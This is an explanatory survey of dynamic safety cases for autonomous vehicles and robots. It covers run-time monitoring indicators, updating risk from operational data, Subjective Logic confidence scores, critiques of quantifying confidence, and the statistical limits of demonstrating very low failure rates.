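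An indicator also differs from a run-time monitor because a violation may give an individual vehicle nothing to act on. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km. One incident in a fleet's first 10 million km may be consistent with that limit, since a fleet that meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one by then. The chance of two or more is only 0.5%, so a second incident would be stronger evidence that the fleet exceeds the limit. A single car could not distinguish these cases using only its own data.

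### Deriving the monitors from the argument

Engineers can't tell from examples of good indicators whether they have all the ones they need. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, object that engineers usually choose what to monitor by judgement, or use whatever data happen to be available. In their method, engineers go through the safety case's argument piece by piece before deployment and ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each piece. Each answer becomes a hypothetical challenge. For each challenge, the engineers specify the counter-evidence that would make it real, what to monitor to detect that counter-evidence, and the trigger at which they will treat the counter-evidence as present.

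The example is a car on public roads, and the claim is that its object detector meets a certain safety requirement. Test results and an argument that the developers worked carefully both support this claim. The table shows four of the challenges.

| Part of the argument | Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its requirement | It performs worse in service | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
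| The test cases cover the operating conditions | The conditions differ from those predicted | Light, surfaces and colours in the camera images | Images fall outside the range of the tests |
| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone has changed the vehicle | Changes to sensors and processors | Notice of a modification |
| Sound development produced the software | Someone has changed the software | Version number | An unapproved version is running |

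Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count any procedure that would reveal the counter-evidence as a run-time monitor, so half of these monitors are paperwork, such as maintenance records that show when someone last calibrated the camera.

In the first row, the detector comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing, so a miss rate 10% above the test rate still meets the requirement and leaves time to investigate. When the trigger is reached, the engineers assess the impact. The tests may have been unrepresentative, the cars may be driving somewhere new, or the trigger may be badly chosen. The problem may affect the whole fleet or one region. The engineers then either write a rebuttal into the safety case, explaining why the system is still safe enough, or act, for example by limiting speed, avoiding some roads or grounding the fleet.

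Counting misses over a longer distance reduces false alarms but takes more time. Suppose the tests showed 2 misses per 1,000 miles, which puts the trigger at 2.2. If the fleet's true rate is still 2, about a third of 1,000-mile stretches will contain 3 or more misses and set off the trigger by chance. Averaging over 200,000 miles cuts these false alarms to about 2%. A large fleet covers that distance in days, but a single hospital shuttle takes years.

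A safety case also needs a way to find missed detections, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of that pedestrian. Koopman suggests comparing three kinds of sensor and counting how often one disagrees with the other two. This finds many misses without human labelling, although it can't find a pedestrian that all three sensors missed.

Koopman and Kane treat a violated indicator as proof that the claim is false. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat it as a reason to investigate, and the investigation may end in a rebuttal. Investigating seems the better policy for noisy counts, since otherwise a third of short stretches would "falsify" a true claim. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest that engineers might rebut a violation by arguing that the risk is still tolerable because other subsystems make up for the weak one. But in the car with the crashing computer, the second computer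 makes up for the first only until it fails too. The rebuttal is sound only if someone recalculates the risk with the weaker component included.

The method's main advantage is that a regulator can compare the list of monitors with the argument and see which claims have no monitor. Like the monitors of proof assumptions, the method can't cover an assumption that nobody wrote down. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left it to future work to conduct independent case studies and test whether the monitors work in service.

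A large safety argument can require more monitors than anyone can run. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat choose which hardware components to monitor using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a dangerous failure. They rank the components by how much the overall risk would rise if each were certain to fail, then calculate how far each component's failure rate can rise before the system misses its target. They record each limit in a "safety contract" that lists the parts of the argument to revisit if the failure rate exceeds the limit.

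In one example, factory vehicles are allowed to lose the ability to detect obstacles at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and the fault tree gives a rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸. The control system has an assumed failure rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³ and a limit of 3.41 × 10⁻¹². If these are hourly rates too, a million vehicles running day and night at the limit would produce one such failure in about 33 years. The contract is useful in that a single failure would be alarming, but years without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the assumed rate is right. This is often true of the most important components, because engineers have made them so reliable that their failure rates can't be measured.

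### Revising the risk of a taxiing aircraft

Indicators and triggers show which part of an argument may be wrong. Denney and Pai also want to know how much the risk has changed, so they attach the measurements to the barriers of a bow-tie diagram.

They are mainly concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually loosen safety measures to get better performance, see no accidents, and end up with a higher risk than anyone approved. They compare it to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit. For example, an airport that wants each aircraft to spend less time on the runway could let the aircraft stray further from the centreline before the camera-based neural network has to hand over to a backup. Each day without an accident would then make the change look harmless.

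Their worked example covers taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. The numbers are illustrative. In 32 flight tests, the handover to the backup worked 24 times, so the barrier starts with a success probability of 75%. After deployment, operators delay the handover, and it fails to meet its original requirement in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Keeping the original requirement is important here, because a metric that someone relaxed along with the barrier would hide the change. Denney and Pai describe the unknown success probability with a beta distribution, which makes the update a matter of adding up successes and trials:

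$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} = 0.714$$

The four failures also mean that something hid the centreline markings at least four times. The estimated probability of hidden markings rises from 10 in 200 (5%) to 14 in 210 (6.7%). With both new values, the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations.

The official risk category is still "low", so a safety manager who looked only at the category would miss the increase in risk. Denney and Pai therefore also calculate the risk ratio by dividing the current risk by the approved risk, and get 1.49. If the operators then delay emergency braking as well, and its success probability drops to 0.96, the risk reaches about 24 per 100,000, 15 times the approved level. Even at that level, there is a 79% chance of completing 1,000 such operations without an overrun.

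The ratio is a good idea because it compares every small change with the approved level instead of last month's. But the example also shows that ten operations can establish little. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would have a 22% chance of failing four or more times in ten operations. It would have a 47% chance of violating the indicator Denney and Pai set for it, which allows no more than two failures in ten.

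However, the estimate responds slowly to a real change. The flight tests measured the barrier before anyone relaxed it, but they carry the same weight as the new data. If the relaxed barrier works 60% of the time, the estimate will take about 64 operations to fall to 65%. When operators have deliberately changed a barrier, it would make more sense to give the old tests less weight or restart the estimate.

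The counting is also inconsistent. The calculation treats the other six operations as successes for the barrier, but not as occasions when something hid the markings. If the markings were visible in those six, the barrier was not needed, so they should not count as successes, and the ratio is about 1.7. If the markings were hidden in all ten operations, the ratio is about 2.1. A real system would require a record of each time the barrier was needed, which is harder to collect than a record of each time it failed.

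The approved level is only assumed to meet the target of one overrun per million taxi operations. Denney and Pai suppose elsewhere that a tenth of operations take place in these conditions. If so, meeting the target allows at most one overrun per 100,000 operations in these conditions, but the starting risk is already 1.6 per 100,000.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) adds rules for acting on such results. It separates an inner loop, which assesses risk during a mission, from an outer loop, which revises the assessment between missions. In the outer loop, an event's assigned probability doesn't need updating as long as the event happens about as often as that probability implies. If an event with a probability of 1% happens three times in the next 200 missions instead of twice, its probability and the estimated risk both go up. If the risk rises but stays below the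 target, engineers can improve a barrier or accept the increase. If the risk exceeds the target, operation should stop. If the risk falls, the design may be more cautious than it needs to be.

### What runs and what is still a plan

Denney and Pai have built part of this connection into AdvoCATE, NASA's software for writing safety cases. The prototype imports data from simulations or sensors as they arrive, calculates the indicators and shows each one in green or red next to the claims and barriers it concerns. It uses single values such as 0.714 without accounting for their uncertainty, which matters a good deal after only ten operations.

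NASA has also run monitors on a physical robot. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* describes work by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues with Troupe, a project to build rovers that map their surroundings together. A rover that is wrong about its own position may hit something or get stuck. A filter smooths the noisy position readings, but very large errors can still make its estimate wrong, so two further controls are meant to catch them. In the bow-tie diagram, the team assumed that each control catches 99% of these errors. The engineers wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English, and software generated the monitoring programs from them. One requirement was that a critically poor position signal must recover within a second.

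In the test, one rover stood on a table for a minute, and the researchers then moved it around, took it off the table and put it back. One monitor counted violations when the position and speed estimates became implausible. The signal requirement failed only during start-up. The results appeared live on the ground control screens. The test showed that a safety case can be turned into a working monitor, but sending the data back into the safety case is future work. The test produced no measured value to replace the 99%.

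Abeywickrama and colleagues have automated a different part. When an engineer saves changes to the list of properties for the inspection robot, such as the probability that it enters a forbidden zone, their plugin reruns the model checker and rewrites the matching section of the safety case with the new results. This keeps the safety case consistent with the model, but not with the robot itself. Engineers still mark by hand which claims need data from operation. The next step, like the reopening of claims, is still a proposal. Software would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and rank them by safety importance and the cost of new evidence.

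Other tools also aim to connect safety cases to operational data. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes software that uses indicators to determine whether each claim currently holds, and *ACCESS* (2024) includes an optional step that lets selected parts of a safety case update automatically during operation. But practical applications "remain scarce", according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which looks for suitable indicators for robots that work alongside people. Most systems that do run also fall short of the 2015 aim of computing confidence. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that run-time monitoring typically reports whether a constraint has been violated, but not a probability of failure, and Sivakumar and colleagues found that methods for calculating confidence in a safety case usually work only at design time.

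### Was the argument valid in the first place?

Some engineers hold the traditional position, summarised by Denney and colleagues, that the argument in a safety case shouldn't need frequent updates, and that if operation forces one, the argument was invalid to begin with. This position has some merit, because a regulator approved the system because of the original argument and passengers have relied on it ever since. Correcting a false claim later doesn't justify the system's earlier use. Koopman and Kane partly agree, since they regard a violated indicator as a sign that somebody missed something, but they think it is better to discover the mistake.

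The objection is strongest against claims that were false from the start, such as the claim about the shuttle's brakes that relied on tests of the wrong model. It is weaker when conditions have changed, such as when the hospital's visitors start wearing dark winter coats, because the claim may have been true when the engineers made it. It hardly applies to fog, which takes the shuttle outside the conditions that its safety argument covers, so a monitor has to detect the fog but the engineers don't have to rewrite the argument.

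Writing the conditions and margins into the argument can therefore avoid much of the apparent need for revision. A claim that the handover works at least 60% of the time remains true if the rate drops from 75% to 71%, but a claim of exactly 75% would need revising. Denney and Pai are closer to the traditional position here than the word "dynamic" suggests. They want the safety case to cover the worst credible effects, and they are wary of systems that trade safety against performance from one situation to the next, because this can start drift.

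An engineer who revises a safety case every week will eventually introduce a mistake. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, expensive and prone to error.

How often a safety case needs correcting is also evidence of how good it was. Koopman recommends tracking surprises, meaning situations that the requirements or the operational design domain left out, in the way software testers track newly found bugs. Suppose that surprises lead to 12 corrections to the shuttle's safety case in the first 10,000 hours of operation, 5 in the second 10,000 and 1 in the third. Most of the gaps that matter in ordinary use have then probably been found. If the counts were 12, 11 and 13 instead, the sceptics would have a good argument that the shuttle went into service too early. The counts are only informative if the team is looking for surprises,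 because a team that dismisses every near miss as harmless will also record very few.

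## Can a single number express how well a safety claim is supported?

In its first winter, the shuttle's detector was late to detect pedestrians three times as often as expected from the track trials. This should lower confidence in the claim about the detector, but by how much? Several research groups have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a claim, and one recent method recalculates it while the vehicle drives.

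### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability can't distinguish a short record from a long one. Suppose one emergency brake works in 10 out of 10 tests, and another in 1,100 out of 1,200. Laplace's rule of succession gives both a success probability of about 0.92. But with 90% probability, the true rate lies between 0.76 and 0.995 for the first brake, and between 0.90 and 0.93 for the second.

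Subjective Logic is a method of calculation that keeps these two cases apart. It describes a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b* that the claim is true, disbelief *d*, and uncertainty *u*, which is the part that the evidence leaves open. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W} \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W} \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

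The constant *W*, usually 2, determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in. The brake with 10 tests has a belief of 0.83, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17. The brake with 1,200 tests has a belief of 0.915, a disbelief of 0.083 and an uncertainty of 0.002.

These three numbers, together called an "opinion", are another way of writing a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each possible success rate is. If *W* is 2 and nobody favours either answer beforehand, the curve has the parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. Its mean is *b* + *u*/2, which is Laplace's estimate again. The curve narrows as observations accumulate.

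### A detector for traffic cones

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies this to a simulated car that has to recognise roadworks. In testing, the car's neural network detected 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. The starting opinion about the network's performance therefore has a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

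The belief of 0.956 is close to the share of cones that the detector finds, but it doesn't show whether that share is high enough for the safety case. The test results make it practically certain that the detector meets a requirement to find 90% of cones, and practically certain that it fails a requirement of 99%, yet the belief is the same in both cases. The Beta distribution is more useful here because it gives the probability that the detector meets a particular requirement, which is about 93% for a requirement of 95%.

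While the car drives, a monitor checks every camera frame and counts a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the software computes a new opinion about this safety performance indicator. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With two violations, the belief is 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are 0.17 each.

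The software then updates the opinion about the claim in two steps:

1. It adds the new evidence to the old, which has the same effect as adding up the counts.
2. It moves part of the belief over to disbelief, in proportion to the new evidence of violations, and leaves the uncertainty alone.

Herd and Heinemann describe the second step in words. The simplest formula that fits their description, for *v* violations in ten frames, multiplies the belief by 1 − *v*/12. Starting from the test results, one window of ten frames then has these effects:

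| Violations in ten frames | Belief after adding the counts | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9560 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.9555 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 0.9551 | 0.796 |
| 5 | 0.9539 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.9519 | 0.159 |

Confidence drops immediately after a violation but recovers slowly. After a single violation, confidence takes about 443 windows without another violation, or two and a half minutes at 30 frames per second, to return to its earlier level.

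In the simulated drives, belief dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief then slowly recovered. On a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time drive left a good deal of uncertainty because it had too few frames.

### Why depart from Bayes' theorem?

The middle column of the table shows what a standard Bayesian update would produce. Even if the detector fails in all ten frames, the belief only drops from 0.956 to 0.952, because ten frames count for little against 2,440 cones. Herd and Heinemann regard a violation as a reason to act promptly, and its absence as weak evidence that builds up gradually. They therefore chose a rule that overreacts to violations.

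The problem is real, but it comes from a particular Bayesian model, which assumes that the detector's success rate never changes. If someone throws mud at the camera, the old tests no longer describe the detector's performance. A different Bayesian model can allow for this. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the camera is faulty, and that a faulty camera causes violations in half of all frames while a healthy one causes them in 1%. Five violations in ten frames then make a fault about 10,000 times as probable as no fault. One violation in ten makes a fault *less* probable than before, since a faulty camera would normally cause more. The penalty rule can't make this distinction, so a stray miss reduces belief in the detector by 8%.

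The rule can also lower belief in a detector over time even if its performance hasn't changed. The penalty for a violation stays the same size as evidence accumulates, while each clean window adds less and less. If a detector causes a violation in one frame in 1,000, evenly spread, belief in it would be only about 0.1 after 100,000 frames. Gradually discounting old evidence would help, and Herd and Heinemann suggest something similar for indicators that update rarely. If only the last thousand or so observations counted, belief in the same detector would stay around 0.92.

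It matters what goes into the counts, too. The tests counted cones, but the monitor counts frames, and the update adds the two together as if they were the same thing. Frames with no cones in range count as successes, so an hour on an empty motorway would raise confidence in a detector that had nothing to detect. (Denney and Pai's aircraft example had much the same problem with taxi operations in which nobody needed the barrier.)

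Adding uncertainty to the test results doesn't necessarily make the estimate more cautious. Herd and Heinemann add some because the test images may not represent real roads. If they raised the uncertainty to 0.10 and kept the ratio of belief to disbelief, the 2,440 cones would count as only 18 observations. Then 100 clean frames, a little over three seconds of driving, would raise the belief to 0.98, above the detector's success rate in the tests.

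The calculation also treats windows as independent. At 30 frames per second, a ten-frame window lasts a third of a second, so a cone hidden in one window is probably still hidden in the next. Two consecutive windows full of violations would cut the belief from 0.956 to below 0.03, even if a single parked lorry caused all of them. Herd and Heinemann plan to model this dependence. They also suggest acting only on drops that persist for a minimum period. This makes sense, but it gives up some of the quick response that justified the rule.

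The biggest obstacle to using the method on a road is that it needs the position of every cone, which the simulator supplies. A real car would have to identify the objects it missed by comparing sensors, and the sensors' errors would also enter the counts.

### One detector, many situations

Pooling all the evidence about a component can hide conditions in which it works badly. *CUBICS* describes a method that divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, low wind, night", and keeps a separate opinion about the component for each one. When the current situation is uncertain, the method splits the evidence. If there is an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, one failure adds 0.8 failures to the rain record and 0.2 to the dry-weather record.

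The researchers first tried the method on invented data with eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen themselves. After 5,000 rounds, the estimates had come close to the true rates, and rare situations still had more uncertainty than common ones. They then tested an object detector on BDD100K, a large collection of labelled road images. For pedestrians, the results included:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
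|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found fewer than a quarter of the pedestrians, but someone who saw only the pooled figure would think its performance was mediocre but very well established. The sample for those conditions is small, with 22 pedestrians, and some may come from the same image. If they are independent, the true detection rate there is probably between 0.12 and 0.40, which is low enough to justify keeping a vehicle that relies on this detector out of such fog.

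To produce a result for the next level of the safety argument, the method combines the opinions for each situation, weighted by how often the situation occurs. The overall success rate for pedestrians was 0.653, the same as the pooled estimate, because the weights matched the mix of situations in the dataset, but the uncertainty was about 21 times as large. The weighting is more useful when the mix changes. On a route with fog at dawn or dusk 30% of the time and clear daylight otherwise, the expected rate would be 0.53.

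In principle, the opinion about a detector could also serve as evidence for the route planner's assumptions. The researchers have tested only one component at a time and leave such chains to future work. Their tests didn't really test the splitting of evidence either, because the software was given the correct situation, either with the invented data or through labels for the images.

That last point matters because misidentifying the situation can do a lot of damage. The researchers simulated such mistakes by moving evidence from clear days into other situations, and concluded that this mainly makes the situations look more alike, without leading to overconfidence. But their formulas suggest that it can lead to overconfidence in rare situations. If the software mislabelled just 1% of the pedestrians from clear days as pedestrians in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected success rate in fog would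 double to 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, so even the 24,650 pedestrians in this test would average only about 24 per situation. With so little data, the starting assumptions affect the estimate. For fog at dawn or dusk, changing the initial guess about the detector from pessimistic to optimistic raised the estimate from 0.22 to 0.28.

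### Other ways to score an argument

Subjective Logic is one of several systems for calculating confidence in a claim. Diemert (2026) examines the main ones in a doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*.

Bayesian networks can link evidence to claims as well as causes to accidents. Diemert's example is the claim that the temperature in Victoria, Canada, will drop below freezing overnight. An expert has a belief of 0.7 in the historical records and 0.9 in a forecasting model. The expert also judges that losing the records would reduce belief in the claim by 30%, that losing the model would reduce it by 80%, and that the claim has a 20% chance of being false even if both are perfect. The network combines these judgements into a belief of 0.67 in the claim. This method is more flexible than multiplying 0.7 by 0.9, but it needs five judgements to score one step of an argument.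 Some methods need two to four inputs for every element, so a real safety case with 500 elements could require up to 2,000 inputs.

Dempster–Shafer theory assigns each claim a belief and a plausibility, where plausibility is the share of the evidence that doesn't count against the claim. A claim that nobody has investigated has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. The three numbers of Subjective Logic carry the same information, since plausibility equals belief plus uncertainty. Subjective Logic mainly adds a direct link to counts and Beta distributions.

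A third approach counts doubts. If engineers have listed four reasons why a claim might be false and eliminated two of them, they write its score as 2|4. This doesn't mean a probability of one half, and it can't be shortened to 1|2. Graydon, a NASA researcher, objected that such scores only rank claims, so it makes no sense to calculate a claim's score from the scores of the claims that support it. The scores also depend on who writes the list. A team that lists ten easy doubts and answers them all scores 10|10, but its score would become 10|11 if it added a hard doubt it couldn't answer.

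### How a high score can hide a missing barrier

The most thorough critique of such methods is Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined twelve published techniques, looking for counterexamples by changing the inventors' own examples as little as possible, so that they couldn't be accused of misusing a technique. They found counterexamples to nine. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that didn't suit this approach.

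Many of their counterexamples show that a technique can hide missing or contrary evidence. Others show that the result depends on how engineers divide up the hazards, which is arbitrary. Averaging, which two of the techniques use, illustrates both problems. Suppose the shuttle's safety case covers five hazards. Four have a confidence of 0.95, and the fifth has a confidence of zero because nobody has addressed it. The average is 0.76. If the engineers split the four well-controlled hazards into twenty narrower ones, each with a confidence of 0.95, the average rises to 0.90, although the shuttle is no safer.

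One of the nine techniques, by Duan and colleagues, used the same three values as Subjective Logic (belief, disbelief and uncertainty), so reporting three numbers instead of one doesn't prevent the problem. The pooled result for pedestrians is a real example of it, because thousands of detections in good weather hid the failures in fog.

Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that the techniques work. Most papers offered a single example with a plausible result. In one of the two empirical studies, 31 master's students rated how strongly some arguments supported their conclusions, on a five-level scale. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements by roughly one level, about as much as the students differed from themselves when they judged the same argument twice. However, the study used the same answers to set up the technique and to test it, and there was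 no way to know whether the students were right. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about a technique agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes a technique, and that controlled experiments or historical studies have to come before anyone uses it to decide whether to put a system into service. This seems right for that decision, since engineers would not accept a new kind of brake on the basis of plausible calculations in one example.

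Many practitioners share these doubts. Diemert interviewed 19 people who prepare or assess safety cases. All used reviews by colleagues, and 12 used defeaters. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively, and at most two had used one on a real system. One participant said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Most of the critics had never tried the methods, though, so their distrust is only limited evidence that the methods aren't useful.

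### Argument first, numbers last

In Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, an assessor first checks whether the argument is logically sound and whether the evidence justifies the claims it supports. The assessor then searches for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and calculates numerical confidence only if the argument withstands them.

Part of the reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, recognise this bias as a valid concern about arguments that present only the case in favour. Diemert gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing everyone on board. The people who prepared its safety case assumed that an aircraft with 30 years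 of service was "safe anyway". If they had put a number on their confidence, it would presumably have been high.

The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends asking how well each piece of evidence would also support the opposite of the claim. One measure of this is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. Suppose a good pedestrian detector passes a clear-weather test 99% of the time, but a bad one passes 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.1, so a pass says almost nothing about which kind of detector it is. If a good detector passes a fog test 90% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, the ratio is 18. A team that wants to confirm what it believes will be tempted to run the clear-weather test a thousand times.

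The framework treats defeaters far more strictly than most numerical methods do. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies it to advanced AI models, a claim with an uninvestigated defeater has no support, and neither does any claim that rests on it, up to the top of the argument. Any probabilities attached to those claims are meaningless until someone investigates the defeater. When the auditors discover that the shuttle's brake tests used a different model of brake, the stopping claim has no valid confidence number until somebody tests the right brake, so they can't just lower the number from 0.95 to 0.90.

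*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and lets a defeater shift belief by degrees. This is more practical for a fleet already on the road, where new doubts turn up constantly and most are minor. But it brings back the risk that a slightly lower score hides a serious gap. The strict rule seems better for doubts about whether evidence is relevant at all, such as when it comes from the wrong brake, and gradual changes seem better for noisy counts.

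### The case for numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby do want numbers, although they put them last. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they point out that words can mislead as well. Before the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers were told that it had a "fair chance" and interpreted the phrase differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. The paper also gives an example of misleading numbers from before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when engineers had serious doubts about how seals would behave in the cold but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the danger.

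They argue mainly that a numerical estimate can reduce costs by helping engineers decide what evidence they can safely leave out. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment require less evidence for components that pose less risk. An estimate can also show which piece of evidence the conclusion depends on most. If better fog trials would raise confidence in the shuttle's main claim by 0.10 and more brake tests would raise it by 0.01, the team can run the fog trials first. The comparison can be useful even if both numbers are inaccurate, as long as the errors don't change which is larger.

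They no longer recommend two of their earlier formulas for general use, although they still consider them appropriate for some steps of an argument. One multiplied the confidence in all the claims that support a conclusion, and the other added up the doubts about them. Both nearly always gave very low confidence in the overall conclusion and depended little on how the argument worked. With 200 supporting claims at 0.99 each, for example, multiplying gives a confidence of 0.13 and adding up the doubts gives a confidence of zero.

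The new method combines confidence differently depending on why a conclusion has several supporting claims. Suppose testing and an automatic analysis of the code each give a confidence of 0.9 that the shuttle's software lacks a certain fault, and either check, if sound, is enough on its own. Multiplying the two gives 0.81, so adding the second check would lower confidence. Confidence should instead be at least 0.9, and it would be 0.99 if errors in the two checks are independent. A different calculation applies when the supporting claims cover different circumstances, such as day and night.

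Bloomfield and Rushby show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't work against this method. The order of assessment helps, because an argument with an unaddressed hazard should fail the logical check before anyone calculates a score. This answers the counterexamples well, but the critique also asked for experiments or historical studies, which the reply doesn't provide. Confidence under their method is still a subjective judgement, preferably one that several assessors agree on. Such agreement would not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod if the assessors had shared a mistaken assumption.

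People may also adjust the inputs until the result looks right. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that manipulated confidence scores can create an illusion of rigour, and recommends recording the reasons for every doubt, including those the team has dismissed. Herd and Heinemann make a related point in favour of their own method, which leaves a trail from each violation to the claim it affected. A regulator can check that trail without relying on the final score.

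Diemert prefers to express belief in a claim with precisely defined words. In his system, *Certus* (2025), an engineer might write that belief in a claim is "very high", and the software represents this as a fuzzy set, a range of values that fit the phrase to different degrees. Engineers can also write conditions, such as belief becoming "low" once an indicator passes 0.25. Using words avoids decimal places that nobody can justify, and makes it harder to mistake a belief of 0.96 for a failure rate of 4 in 100. But someone still has to choose the 0.25 threshold and decide whether "high" is enough to keep the shuttle running.

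Numerical methods have the same difficulty with thresholds. Diemert asks what it means if confidence in a safety case rises from 0.87 to 0.89 after some improvements. Statisticians have standard tests for whether a difference between two samples is larger than chance would produce, but there is no such test for scores that rest largely on expert judgement. An automatic rule that reopens a claim at 0.95 would treat 0.949 and 0.951 differently, even though two competent assessors could easily disagree by more than that.

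## How much safe operation justifies confidence in a very low failure rate?

Scores for safety claims depend heavily on expert judgement, while confidence in a failure rate starts from a record anyone can check, such as how far a fleet has driven and how many people it has injured. But when the bound on the failure rate is very low, even a long record without failures is weak evidence that the system meets it, so assessors need judgement here too.

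The basic calculations assume that neither the system nor its surroundings change, so software updates and new cities need a further argument.

### Why testing alone falls short

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, just one of an aircraft's many critical systems would have about a 10% chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

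They then work out how much a failure-free test proves. If an assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and the system runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would already need to have seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Only very strong prior knowledge can shorten the test. In one example, an assessor who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of running a million more essentially has to believe that before the test starts.

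Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

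Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. By one calculation, a system that receives one input a day could reach the same standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

Computers have since become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt is then about the simulation and the software that marks each result as right or wrong. They also object to being cited for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do.

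### The rule of three and 275 million miles

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of causing a death in any given mile, and that miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make a clean record surprising for a car that is no better than *p*, say with a probability of at most 5%, the test has to be long enough that

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

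because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* is 275 million miles. *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (Strigini) notes that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that self-driving cars have a death rate a hundred times lower would take 27.5 billion miles.

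To support the hospital shuttle's bound of one injury per million kilometres, the rule requires 3 million kilometres without an injury. One shuttle covering 300 km a day would take 27 years. Twenty shuttles would take 500 days, if they are all the same and pooling their records makes sense.

In classical statistics, the 95% in these results means that a car with a rate of *p* or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that a car which passes is better than *p*. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, and the result depends on how probable a good car was before the test.

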